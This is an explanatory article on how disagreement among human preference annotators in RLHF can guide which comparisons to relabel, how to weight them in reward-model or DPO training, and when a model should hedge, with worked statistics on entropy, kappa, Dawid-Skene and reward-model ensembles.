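# Using annotator disagreement to decide what to label, what to down-weight and when to abstain

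## How preference labels are collected and what disagreement can decide

A language model first learns to write by predicting the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it reproduces the text's patterns, including harmful ones, so developers correct it with human judgments. They show people, called annotators, two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer the annotators chose. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

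Annotators often pick different winners. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that any two annotators agreed about 73% of the time when OpenAI collected judgments for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences. Developers usually count the votes and keep only the winner. The losing votes could still help decide which comparisons to label next, how much a contested comparison should count in training, and which prompts call for something other than a single confident answer.

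### One comparison, from prompt to reward model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints excerpts of two model responses to the prompt "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", which comes from a preference dataset called MultiPref. Response A is 356 words long and works through a list of factors to consider. Response B is 53 words long and opens by saying that the choice depends on personal preference. The prompt and the two responses make one comparison. Suppose five annotators judge it, and three choose A and two choose B.

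The team now has to turn five votes into a form a training algorithm can use. According to Zhang and colleagues, standard practice is to take the majority's choice, so the team stores one label, "A beats B".

A reward model comes next. This is a model that takes a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, the reward. Write r_A and r_B for the rewards of the two responses. To connect rewards with votes, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of choices between two options:

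P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here P(A over B) is the probability that an annotator prefers A, and σ is the sigmoid (or logistic) function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the reward margin, r_A − r_B, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, 0.5 gives 62%, and 3 gives 95%. Inverting the formula gives the margin that matches a vote share p, the proportion of the annotator population that would prefer A. If p is 60%, the margin is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Five votes give only an estimate of p.

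Training needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the current rewards fit the labels. For a comparison with the label "A beats B" it is

loss = −log σ(r_A − r_B)

With a margin of 0.5, the loss is 0.47. If the reward model scored the rejected response higher instead, giving a margin of −0.5, the loss would be 0.97. The training algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the average loss over all the comparisons. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from the original model.

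Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, keeps the same loss but computes the reward from the language model's own probabilities. Let π(A) be the probability that the model in training gives to response A for this prompt, and π_ref(A) the probability that a frozen reference copy gives to it. The loss is then

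loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

where the constant β controls how closely the model stays to the reference. When training begins both ratios are 1, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as A becomes more likely and B less likely than under the reference: with β at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B brings the loss to 0.63. DPO does give some comparisons larger updates than others, but the size depends on how wrongly the model currently orders the two responses, and the number of annotators who voted for A plays no part in it.

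### What the majority label leaves out

If all five annotators had chosen A, the team would have stored the same label. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) mainly criticize existing methods for treating a 3-to-2 vote like a 5-to-0 vote, and so pushing the model to widen the gap between the two responses with full confidence.

In the necklace comparison, a margin of 0.41 matches the observed 60% preference for A and gives a loss of 0.51 on the majority label. A margin of 3, which predicts that 95% of annotators prefer A, gives a loss of 0.05, so the accurate prediction has ten times the loss of the overconfident one. In practice, a reward model scores thousands of comparisons with the same parameters, and similar comparisons in which the shorter answer won will reduce the margin, but it will still be too large. If 70% of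 annotators prefer the longer answer on every prompt of this sort, random panels of five will return a majority for the longer answer about 84% of the time, and a reward model trained on those majorities would learn 84% instead of 70%.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the votes are for. If one response is correct and the other is not, and each annotator independently finds the correct one 70% of the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority of five right 84% of the time, which is the sharpening the team wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes the purposes annotators can serve. They may stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case themselves, and then disagreement is statistical noise and a single label is often appropriate. A single label is also defensible for questions of fact. When the aim is to learn a community's standards, however,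 the percentage is what the team set out to estimate. Coyne also considers annotators who have some authority of their own over how the system behaves, like a small legislature. Majority rule is the customary default there, but in Coyne's view it needs a further moral argument.

Finer scales can still lose this information. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked three to five annotators to grade each comparison from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero on the scale. They kept the three grades that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. Suppose the five necklace annotators had given −2, −2, −1, 1 and 2. The three closest grades average −1.67, which rounds to −2, "Response 1 is better". All five average −0.4, which rounds to a tie. The rule discards both grades for Response 2, so the label shows a stronger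 preference than the full panel's average. An outlying grade may well be a mistake, which is a reason to drop it, but the rule also removes honest minority judgments.

Many comparisons get only one label. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were labeled by only one contractor each, to save money. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that repeated labels could help identify where annotators disagree, and so where a single model is unlikely to suit all of them.

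### Three decisions that the votes can inform

A team with a limited budget has to choose between buying another vote on a comparison it already has and buying a first vote on a new one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics of the field, treats this as a problem of experimental design, which means deciding which comparisons to give to which annotators to learn the most about the reward. Choosing items by their expected value for learning is called active querying. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used a simple rule based on disagreement to collect *HelpSteer2*, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Three annotators scored each response on a five-point scale, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, the team recruited two more annotators for that item. Items averaged 3.41 annotators, so most needed only three.

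After annotators vote on a comparison, developers must decide how much it should count in training. The crudest option is to drop it, giving it a weight of zero. Huang and colleagues instead multiply each comparison's DPO loss by a weight that grows with the agreement among its annotators, and they give more weight to annotators whom their method estimates to be reliable. With five equally reliable annotators and the method's scaling constant set to 1, a 5–0 comparison gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 comparison gets 0.51. The 3–2 comparison still trains the model to prefer the response the majority chose, but less strongly. Another option is to replace the majority label with a soft label, a training target equal to the observed vote share.

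Abstention means declining to give a single verdict or answer. A system that judges responses can abstain by passing a comparison to a person, and a chatbot can abstain by hedging, asking what the user meant, or refusing. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear case for hedging. Asked for the year of Malaysia's independence, one person may say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Training on whichever date wins a vote teaches the model to drop a historically meaningful answer. A response that gives and explains both dates serves everybody better. Whether a chatbot should abstain depends on the prompt, but each vote compares only two particular responses to it, so one split vote is weak grounds for abstaining. The case is stronger when plausible responses to the same prompt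 repeatedly divide annotators.

### Why one split vote does not settle all three

A single disagreement score can't determine when to collect more votes, cut the weight or hedge the answer, as the necklace comparison shows. Both responses hedge, one at length and one briefly. If the annotators split because some like detail and others find it tiresome (a kind of difference that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the ordinary ambiguities of preference data), then telling the model to hedge accomplishes nothing. More votes would estimate the share of people who like long answers more precisely, but they wouldn't make the two groups agree. Lowering the weight is reasonable if the team wants one default length for everybody, but the split is information worth keeping if the team wants to fit the length to the user.

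Annotators may also disagree because one of them misread a response. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) points out, for labels of hateful posts, that a single misreading could produce a 2–1 split when there are only three votes. In that case, another vote is worth paying for, and it makes sense to give the label less weight until that vote arrives. The finished chatbot has no reason to hedge, because the question itself is not in dispute.

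Votes can also split because the responses are about equally good. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reported significant disagreement even among annotators who understood the task the same way and tried to be consistent, and noted that similar outputs are especially hard to rank. In such cases, a team can take no further action on the comparison. More votes would mostly confirm that about half of annotators prefer each response, a model would learn little from the comparison, and either response would do.

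The Malaysian dates are a different case again, because more votes would not make the less popular date wrong. It seems right to give little weight to a comparison between "1957" and "1963", since neither bare answer should win. But a comparison between "1957" and a response that explains both dates deserves full weight, because the model can learn to hedge only from comparisons like this. A team that down-weighted every comparison on the prompt would lose this training signal as well as the noise.

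For some prompts, even a lopsided vote is reason to abstain. Another prompt that Zhang and colleagues discuss asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea and the other starts to list methods. Suppose four out of five annotators prefer the list. Zhang and colleagues note that some developers want a consistent policy under which the model refuses if any user believes it should. Under that policy, the fifth annotator's preference is enough for the model to refuse. InstructGPT's developers raised a related concern about averaging preferences. When a text disproportionately affects a minority group, they suggested, it may be right to give annotators from that group more weight, even if they disagree with the majority.

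Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* whether a given vote expresses a preference at all, since people asked to choose will choose even when they have no view. They recommend excluding or down-weighting votes cast without a view. If annotators disagreed because some took "helpful" to mean informative and others took it to mean emotionally supportive, the remedy is to rewrite the instructions, since more votes under the old wording would reproduce the split. Real preferences belong in the training data, with methods that can represent more than one of them.

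A team can't tell from a 3 to 2 vote which of these reasons explains the disagreement. Wang and colleagues removed items from HelpSteer2 when helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points after extra annotators and quality checks, though they recognized that such differences can come from individual preference as well as misunderstanding. To tell these causes apart, a team has to collect more than a single vote from each annotator. It can ask the same annotator the same question on another day, which Ghafouri and colleagues propose as a way to test whether the annotator lacks an opinion. It can also ask for reasons, as the HelpSteer3 team did when it required annotators to justify every grade in a sentence or two.

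## Measuring disagreement on a single comparison

The vote share p is the fraction of a population that would choose A, where the population might be all the annotators a team could have hired or the people who will use the finished model. If k of n annotators choose A, the observed share p̂ = k/n estimates p. We ignore ties for now, so every vote is for A or B.

### Variance and entropy

If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B counts as 0, the variance of the votes across the population is p(1 − p), where p is the share of votes for A. The variance is 0 when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when the population divides evenly. Twice the variance is the probability that two randomly chosen annotators disagree, which is easier to picture. At p = 0.8, the variance is 0.16, so two randomly chosen annotators disagree 32% of the time.

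Using p̂ in place of p gives an answer that is too low on average, because the votes in a panel lie closer to the panel's own average than to the population's. The estimate falls short by a factor of (n − 1)/n, so multiplying by n/(n − 1) corrects it:

estimated variance = n/(n − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂)

For the 3–2 necklace vote this is 5/4 × 0.24, or 0.30. Counting pairs gives the same result, because five annotators form ten pairs, six of the pairs disagree, and half of 60% is 0.30. The correction makes the estimates right on average over many comparisons, but individual estimates can exceed 0.25, the maximum true variance of a two-way vote, as this one does.

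Vote entropy is the other common measure:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy runs from 0 bits for a unanimous vote to 1 bit for an even split. On two-way votes, entropy and variance rank comparisons in the same order, but entropy is more sensitive to small minorities. When 5% of annotators dissent, variance is at 19% of its maximum and entropy at 29%. Entropy calculated from a few votes is too low on average, and no formula based on a fixed number of votes corrects it exactly. If 80% of annotators favor one side, the entropy of four votes averages 0.51 bits, against a true value of 0.72.

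### What four votes can show

Suppose 80% of a population of annotators prefer A, and a team asks four annotators chosen at random. Their votes are unanimous 41% of the time and split 2–2 15% of the time. If the population is evenly divided, four votes are still unanimous 12.5% of the time, and they split 2–2 only 37.5% of the time. So four votes, whether unanimous or split 2–2, don't reliably show whether the population has a clear favorite.

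A Bayesian estimate shows how uncertain p remains after four votes. The estimate starts by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each vote for A multiplies the probability of a given p by p, and each vote for B multiplies it by 1 − p. After a votes for A and b for B, the result is a Beta distribution with parameters a + 1 and b + 1. A 2–2 split gives Beta(3, 3), which has a mean of 0.5 and puts 95% of the probability between 0.15 and 0.85. The probability that at least 70% of the population prefers the same option is still about one in three.

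| Votes | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance | Entropy (bits) | Mean variance under the Beta distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 3–1 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 2–2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The last column varies much less than the others. A team that sorts comparisons by corrected variance will treat 4–0 and 2–2 as opposite extremes, although the votes justify a smaller distinction.

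The right starting distribution also depends on the dataset. If a dataset has four comparisons that would split the annotator pool 80–20 for every one that would split it evenly, 62% of its 2–2 splits come from the 80–20 comparisons. A team can estimate these proportions from its own data and use them instead of a flat starting distribution.

The best evidence on how fast the measures settle as votes accumulate comes from a different task. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 judgments on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Entropy calculated from three votes had a correlation of only 0.44 with entropy calculated from all 100. The correlation rose to 0.74 with 10 votes and 0.85 with 20. Preference votes have different options, so these figures won't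 carry over exactly, but three or four votes are probably too few to rank comparisons reliably by disagreement.

Some uses need fewer votes than others. Kohli also trained models on subsamples of the votes and measured how much they improved on a model trained on majority labels. Three votes per item captured 81% of the improvement that 100 votes gave in matching the distribution of human answers, but only 51% of the improvement in identifying which items people disagree about. According to Kohli, a few votes are enough to estimate the largest share reasonably well, but entropy also depends on the small shares.

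Starting from a flat distribution is equivalent to adding one imaginary vote for each option, which pulls a small panel's result towards an even split. In Kohli's experiments with three real votes, this made the trained models match the human distribution less well than with no adjustment. Adding only a third of a vote per option did no harm with three votes and helped with ten.

### Ties and strength of preference

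Annotators are often allowed to declare a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) counts about 26% of votes as ties in a version of MultiPref filtered by length, and ignores them in both training and evaluation. Huang and colleagues also leave ties out when they measure agreement on a comparison, but keep them when they estimate which response is better. They reason that a tie usually expresses uncertainty or indifference, and that only a vote for one side is evidence of which response is better. The drawback is that two votes for A and two ties count as perfect agreement, just as four votes for A do.

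Treating a tie as a third category keeps it in the calculation, but entropy then gives odd results because it does not account for a tie lying between A and B. Two votes for A and two for B have an entropy of 1 bit. One vote for A, two ties and one vote for B have an entropy of 1.5 bits, although these annotators are closer together. Variance correctly shows less disagreement in the second case. If a vote for A scores 1, a tie 0 and a vote for B −1, the variance is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

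The same approach extends to graded preferences. MultiPref's annotators say whether their preferred response is clearly or only slightly better, so a team could score the votes from −2 to 2. If two annotators clearly prefer A and two call a tie, the variance is 1. The variance is also 1 if two slightly prefer A and two slightly prefer B, but only the second panel disagrees about the winner. A single variance mixes disagreement over direction with disagreement over strength. It also depends on treating the step from "tie" to "slightly better" as equal to the step from "slightly better" to "clearly better". It seems safer to record the proportions for A, tie and B, and keep the strengths separately.

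### Agreement across a whole dataset

Papers that release preference data usually report one agreement figure for all of it. The raw percentage of agreement is hard to interpret because people who vote at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts that chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks the first response half the time, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.46. If each instead picks the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa drops to 0.16. On a graded scale, weighted kappa penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. With quadratic weights, a two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement.

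Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two annotators, Fleiss' kappa for larger groups who all judge every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when different people judge different items. Most preference datasets are of the last kind.

None of these coefficients identifies the contested comparisons. In a dataset where every comparison splits 80–20 and A is the favorite half the time, two random annotators agree 68% of the time, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is 0.36. Kappa is also 0.36 in a dataset where 64% of comparisons split evenly and the other 36% are unanimous. A team could reasonably treat all the comparisons in the first dataset alike, but in the second it would want to know which ones are evenly split.

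High agreement can also come from the instructions. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a UCLA project that sorted television programs by how violent they were. The researchers focused on getting annotators to agree and ended up putting *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The labels were consistent, but they no longer measured what viewers mean by violence.

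### How often annotators diverge, and over what

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes behind two public datasets that had been released with only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four votes each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each with three to five annotators who scored the two responses separately. Zhang and colleagues converted each annotator's scores into a vote by subtracting one from the other, and counted a one-point difference as a slight preference and a difference of two or more as a significant one.

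Zhang and colleagues call a comparison "diverging" if its annotators disagree about which response is better and at least one of them has more than a slight preference. This describes 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. A stricter definition requires each response to have at least one annotator who significantly prefers it. In the held-out samples used to test their models, 74 of 500 MultiPref comparisons (15%) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 comparisons (12%) met the stricter definition. Agreement between annotators, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

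The gap between MultiPref's 39% and HelpSteer2's 24% doesn't show that MultiPref's comparisons are that much more contentious, because each extra vote is another chance for someone to dissent. If 80% of a population prefers A, three votes include at least one on each side 48% of the time, and four votes do so 59% of the time. MultiPref has four annotators per comparison, while HelpSteer2 mostly has three. HelpSteer2's annotators also scored the responses rather than comparing them directly, so two equal scores count as a tie even though no annotator was asked to choose between the responses.

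Zhang and colleagues examined 100 diverging comparisons from each dataset and identified ten reasons annotators diverged. Several reasons can apply to the same comparison, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
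| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |

A prompt that asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program) can be read in more than one way. One response describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other displays a command line and waits for input. Refusals appear much more often in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from an Anthropic dataset about harmful requests.

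Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences account for most disagreement, with more than 75% of cases involving matters such as length, complexity or the reading of an unclear prompt. It is plausible that preferences account for most disagreement, but the precise figure is less certain. Three of the authors independently classified 50 further comparisons from each dataset, and their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when the full sets of causes had to match. With credit for partly matching sets, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.68 and 0.62. They also had to infer why the annotators disagreed. If one response is seven times as long as the other, length is an obvious candidate, but one of the annotators may have missed an error in the longer response.

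### Estimating a true label with the Dawid-Skene model

All the measures so far give each vote the same weight, which is a poor choice if some annotators are careless. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) repeats a distinction from Klaus Krippendorff, who created the alpha coefficient. He separated random variation, which occurs in all human labeling, from systematic disagreement, which depends on the items or on who the annotators are. The standard method for estimating annotators' errors comes from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene.

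Their model assumes that every comparison has one true, unobserved label. Each annotator has a confusion matrix, a table that gives the probability of each vote for each possible true label, so the model can account for bias as well as accuracy. For example, an annotator who tends to choose the first response, A, might vote for it 90% of the time when A is truly better and 80% of the time when B is. This person's vote for A multiplies the odds that A is better by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, while a vote for B doubles the odds that B is better. According to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), the model suits cases where annotators seem to have their own systematic biases, and it outperforms majority voting when their patterns of error differ.

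The difficulty is circular, since finding the true labels requires the confusion matrices and finding the matrices requires the labels. The model gets around this by guessing one and improving the other in turn. Given the current matrices, the probability that the true label is t is

P(truth = t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, v₁) × C₂(t, v₂) × …

where π(t) is the proportion of comparisons whose true label is t, v₁ is annotator 1's vote, and C₁(t, v₁) is the probability that annotator 1 casts that vote when the truth is t. Given these probabilities, the model re-estimates each matrix by counting how often the annotator cast each vote, weighting every comparison by the probability that its true label is t.

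Here are three annotators and four comparisons.

| Comparison | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | A |

The initial probability of A is its vote share, which is 2/3 on comparisons 1 and 2 and 1/3 on comparisons 3 and 4. Annotator 1 voted for A on the first two, which account for 4/3 of the total probability of 2, so the estimated rate at which annotator 1 votes for A when A is correct is 2/3. For annotator 3 it is 1/3. Both annotators have the same estimated rates of voting for B when B is correct, and π is 1/2 for each label.

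For comparison 1, the probability of the observed votes is 2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or 8/27, if A is correct, and 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/27, if B is correct, so the probability of A rises from 67% to 89%. One more round lowers annotator 3's estimated accuracy to 1/9 and raises the probability of A to 99.8%.

By this point the model counts annotator 3's vote for B as evidence for A. That is right if annotator 3 misunderstood the interface and pressed the wrong button every time. But suppose A is the longer response in comparisons 1 and 2, and B is the longer one in comparisons 3 and 4. The same table could then come from three careful people, two of whom like detail while the third prefers brevity. The votes alone can't show which explanation is correct. They also don't determine who is reliable. The procedure sides with the majority because it starts from the majority. If it had started by trusting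 annotator 3, it would have ended by marking the other two as almost always wrong, and that solution fits the votes equally well.

Few annotators dissent every time. More realistically, an annotator agrees with the majority when one response is plainly better, but prefers the shorter response in the half of the comparisons where length decides. The model will estimate this annotator's accuracy at near 50%, the same as for someone who flips a coin.

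Teams commonly turn the matrix into a single reliability score by averaging the probabilities of a correct vote over the true labels, as *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes. Huang and colleagues use this score to weight votes in training. They say their latent preference is a statistical device that isn't meant to impose one objectively correct answer, but the calculation still penalizes a consistent minority. They also say the scores allow for how difficult each annotator's comparisons were, but the basic model has no term for difficulty, since an annotator's matrix is the same on every comparison. A later model called GLAD adds one by setting the probability of a correct vote to σ(αβ), where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. This helps avoid penalizing annotators for getting hard comparisons, but it doesn't help with differences in taste, which GLAD can only represent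 as hard questions with correct answers.

Kohli advises keeping the raw counts, because models that assume a single true label erase information about how people disagree. That seems right for style and contested values, but less so for comparisons that depend on a checkable fact. Running such a model only on factual comparisons would also give fairer scores, because a preference for brevity would be less likely to be counted as an error.

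### Disagreement between groups of annotators

Because p is a share of some population, hiring different people can change it. This can be tested with MultiPref, where each comparison has two votes from ordinary crowd workers and two from people with relevant expertise. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two groups. The two experts on a comparison disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a group often has no majority. Depending on how the analyst breaks ties, the groups choose opposite winners on 2.5% to 29.8% of comparisons.

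Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where both crowd workers agreed and both experts agreed. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. The other differences involve ties. A second dataset, built on a set of chatbot test questions called MT-Bench, gave similar results. There, the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

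These figures show how much a label can depend on who votes, but they don't show that experts and crowd workers have different preferences, because two votes per group is a very small sample. If both groups came from a single population in which 80% prefer A, each group would be unanimous on 68% of comparisons, and when both were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners 11% of the time. That is more than the 9.2% Jha observed. Jha doesn't report the reversal rate between two pairs of votes drawn without regard to expertise, which would be a useful baseline.

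Another part of the paper provides somewhat better evidence of a real difference. Jha had three language models judge a sample of the same comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha first attributed this pattern to noisier expert labels, which could produce it. He withdrew that explanation because it predicted a larger gap for more self-consistent judges, but theirs was smaller.

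Jha used the votes to rank the six language models that had written the MultiPref responses, and experts and crowd workers produced the same order. MT-Bench's two groups also agreed on the order of its six models. Differences on individual comparisons partly cancel when a model's score averages thousands of comparisons. But the agreement in MultiPref was partly luck, because switching between experts and crowd workers shifted a model's win rate by about 1.9 points, and two neighboring models were only 0.8 points apart. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed position in 28% of the samples. He estimates that this probability would be 86% for a ranking of ten models, assuming that they are evenly spaced and that their shifts are independent. A stable ranking is weak evidence that the labels are reliable enough to train a reward model, which learns from individual comparisons.

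### Reading behavior as a check on attention

A record of how annotators read might separate carelessness from taste where votes can't. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) built PreferRead, a dataset in which three annotators judged each of 1,000 comparisons. The interface blurred all the text except the words under the mouse pointer, so the researchers could record what each person read and for how long. Agreement was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.25.

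Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of that. Annotators who disagreed read as large a share of the words as those who agreed, and they read more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word against 315. They were also more likely to go back and forth between the two responses, which looks more like difficulty choosing than lack of interest. Annotators who agreed, however, were more likely to return to a passage at least once. Most of these differences are small, and people don't normally read through a moving window.

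The clearest use of a reading record is to catch votes cast with almost no reading. de Langis and colleagues discarded the 1.9% of judgments in which the annotator had read less than a tenth of the words. They also suggest flagging unusually fast reading as a possible sign of poor quality, though they didn't test whether removing those votes improves the labels. The record has to cover the whole response, because annotators skipped more words towards the end, especially in the response they rejected. Someone who stops halfway through a long answer may have seen enough to dislike it, or may have missed an error in the last paragraph.

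## How annotator disagreement differs from ensemble disagreement

Annotator votes measure disagreement only on comparisons that people have judged. An ensemble of reward models, meaning several models trained for the same task, can score any response. But the spread of those scores measures something other than annotator disagreement, so it is not a substitute for a panel of annotators.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data with the same settings, then had each score an answer that correctly named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster as the creators of Superman. Few annotators would dispute that answer, but the ten scores varied widely. The necklace comparison could easily produce the opposite pattern. Annotators split 3–2 on it, but ten reward models that had seen enough similar comparisons could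 agree closely on how many people prefer the longer response.

### Two kinds of uncertainty in one prediction

Suppose an ensemble has K members, and member k predicts that a randomly chosen annotator will pick A with probability p_k. Let p̄ be the average of these predictions and H the entropy of a two-way vote, in bits. Then

H(p̄) = (1/K) × [H(p₁) + … + H(p_K)] + I

The left side is the total entropy of the ensemble's prediction. The average on the right is the mean entropy of the members' predictions, which measures how unpredictable the vote would still be if the team knew which member was correct. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the vote and the choice of member. It measures how much the team can expect to learn from one new vote about which member is correct.

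Mean entropy stands for aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however much data the model has seen, given the information it receives. Mutual information stands for epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge and which more data can reduce. The average prediction is 50% in every row of this table:

| Members' predictions | Total entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
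| All 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Half 0.95, half 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Half 0.6, half 0.4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

When every member predicts 0.5, a new vote provides no evidence for one member over another. When half predict 0.95 and half 0.05, a single vote for A raises the probability that the first half is correct from 50% to 95%. That is why some methods for choosing what to label are designed to select items with high mutual information. The last row has low mutual information even though its members pick opposite winners, because both halves give A nearly the same probability.

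Variance splits in the same way, into the variance of the members' predictions and the average vote variance they predict. For the members that predict 0.95 and 0.05, these are 0.2025 and 0.0475, which add up to a total variance of 0.25.

The arithmetic always holds, but calling one part aleatoric and the other epistemic requires assumptions about the ensemble members. They must represent the range of models that the data leave plausible. If they share a blind spot, mutual information will be low on the comparisons where epistemic uncertainty is highest. They must also be able to represent the true vote share, and they must learn from individual votes or from soft labels that preserve the proportions. If the team trains them on majority labels, mean entropy measures uncertainty about the majority label, which can be much lower than the disagreement among annotators.

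The amount of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the models' inputs. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer long answers and 40% always prefer short ones. A model given only the prompt and responses can at best predict a 60% chance that an annotator will choose the longer answer, which has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A model also given the annotator's identity could predict every vote, so the entropy would be zero even though the annotators disagree just as much.

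### What RewardUQ assumes about rewards

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, assumes that each response has one fixed true reward and that votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Under these assumptions, all the randomness is in the votes. The reward itself has no aleatoric uncertainty, so any uncertainty about it is epistemic.

The true margin determines how much annotators disagree. The spread of the ensemble members' estimates of that margin measures the ensemble's uncertainty about it. If ten members all estimate a margin of 0, the spread is zero, even though they all predict that annotators will divide evenly.

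A margin of 0 can mean that annotators find two responses equally good, or that half strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B. A fixed reward can only represent the second case as a 50% chance that an annotator prefers either response.

*RewardUQ* also describes a rival assumption, that the reward varies at random around an average. This extra variation moves the predicted vote towards 50%. A margin of 3 normally means that 95% of annotators prefer A, but if the margin varies with a standard deviation of 3, the figure drops to about 80%. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) trains models of this kind, which output a mean and a standard deviation for each response. *RewardUQ* classifies that standard deviation as aleatoric, while Yan and colleagues read it as the model's confidence in its own score. Since the same output can't safely serve as both, a team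 that wants to use it to find contested comparisons should first check it against real votes.

Reward scores can also make an ensemble look more divided than it is, because the training loss depends only on the margin between two scores. One model might score A and B at 1 and 0 while another scores them at 6 and 5. Both predict that 73% of annotators prefer A, but their scores for A have a standard deviation of 3.5. *RewardUQ* deals with this by adding a loss term that pulls rewards towards zero. Some of the spread in the Superman scores could have the same cause, so it is safer to compare margins, or to give all the models a common zero point before comparing their scores.

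*RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small scoring networks on top of one frozen language model, an ensemble of lightweight adapters trained throughout the model, a method that randomly switches off parts of one network, and a Bayesian version of a single scoring layer. Each method gives a range for each reward, and a prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The evaluation score favors confident correct predictions and penalizes confident mistakes.

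No method was best in every case. The two methods that keep the language model frozen did better when they started from a model already trained to predict rewards, and this often made more difference than the choice of method. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence.

These results show whether a model's uncertainty estimates predict when it will pick the wrong response. The paper doesn't test whether the estimates track disagreement among people, and its main training dataset, UltraFeedback, consists of AI feedback. *RewardUQ* also doesn't train a language model on the rewards, so it can't show which method best prevents reward overoptimization.

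### Confident agreement on contested comparisons

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer the longer answer on every prompt like the necklace one, and a team collects a very large number of such comparisons. It trains an ensemble on the majority label for each. What the ensemble learns depends on how many votes lie behind a label:

| Votes behind each label | Labels favoring the longer answer | Mean entropy the ensemble approaches |
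|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.97 bits |
| 5 | 68% | 0.90 bits |
| 25 | 85% | 0.62 bits |
| 101 | 98% | 0.14 bits |

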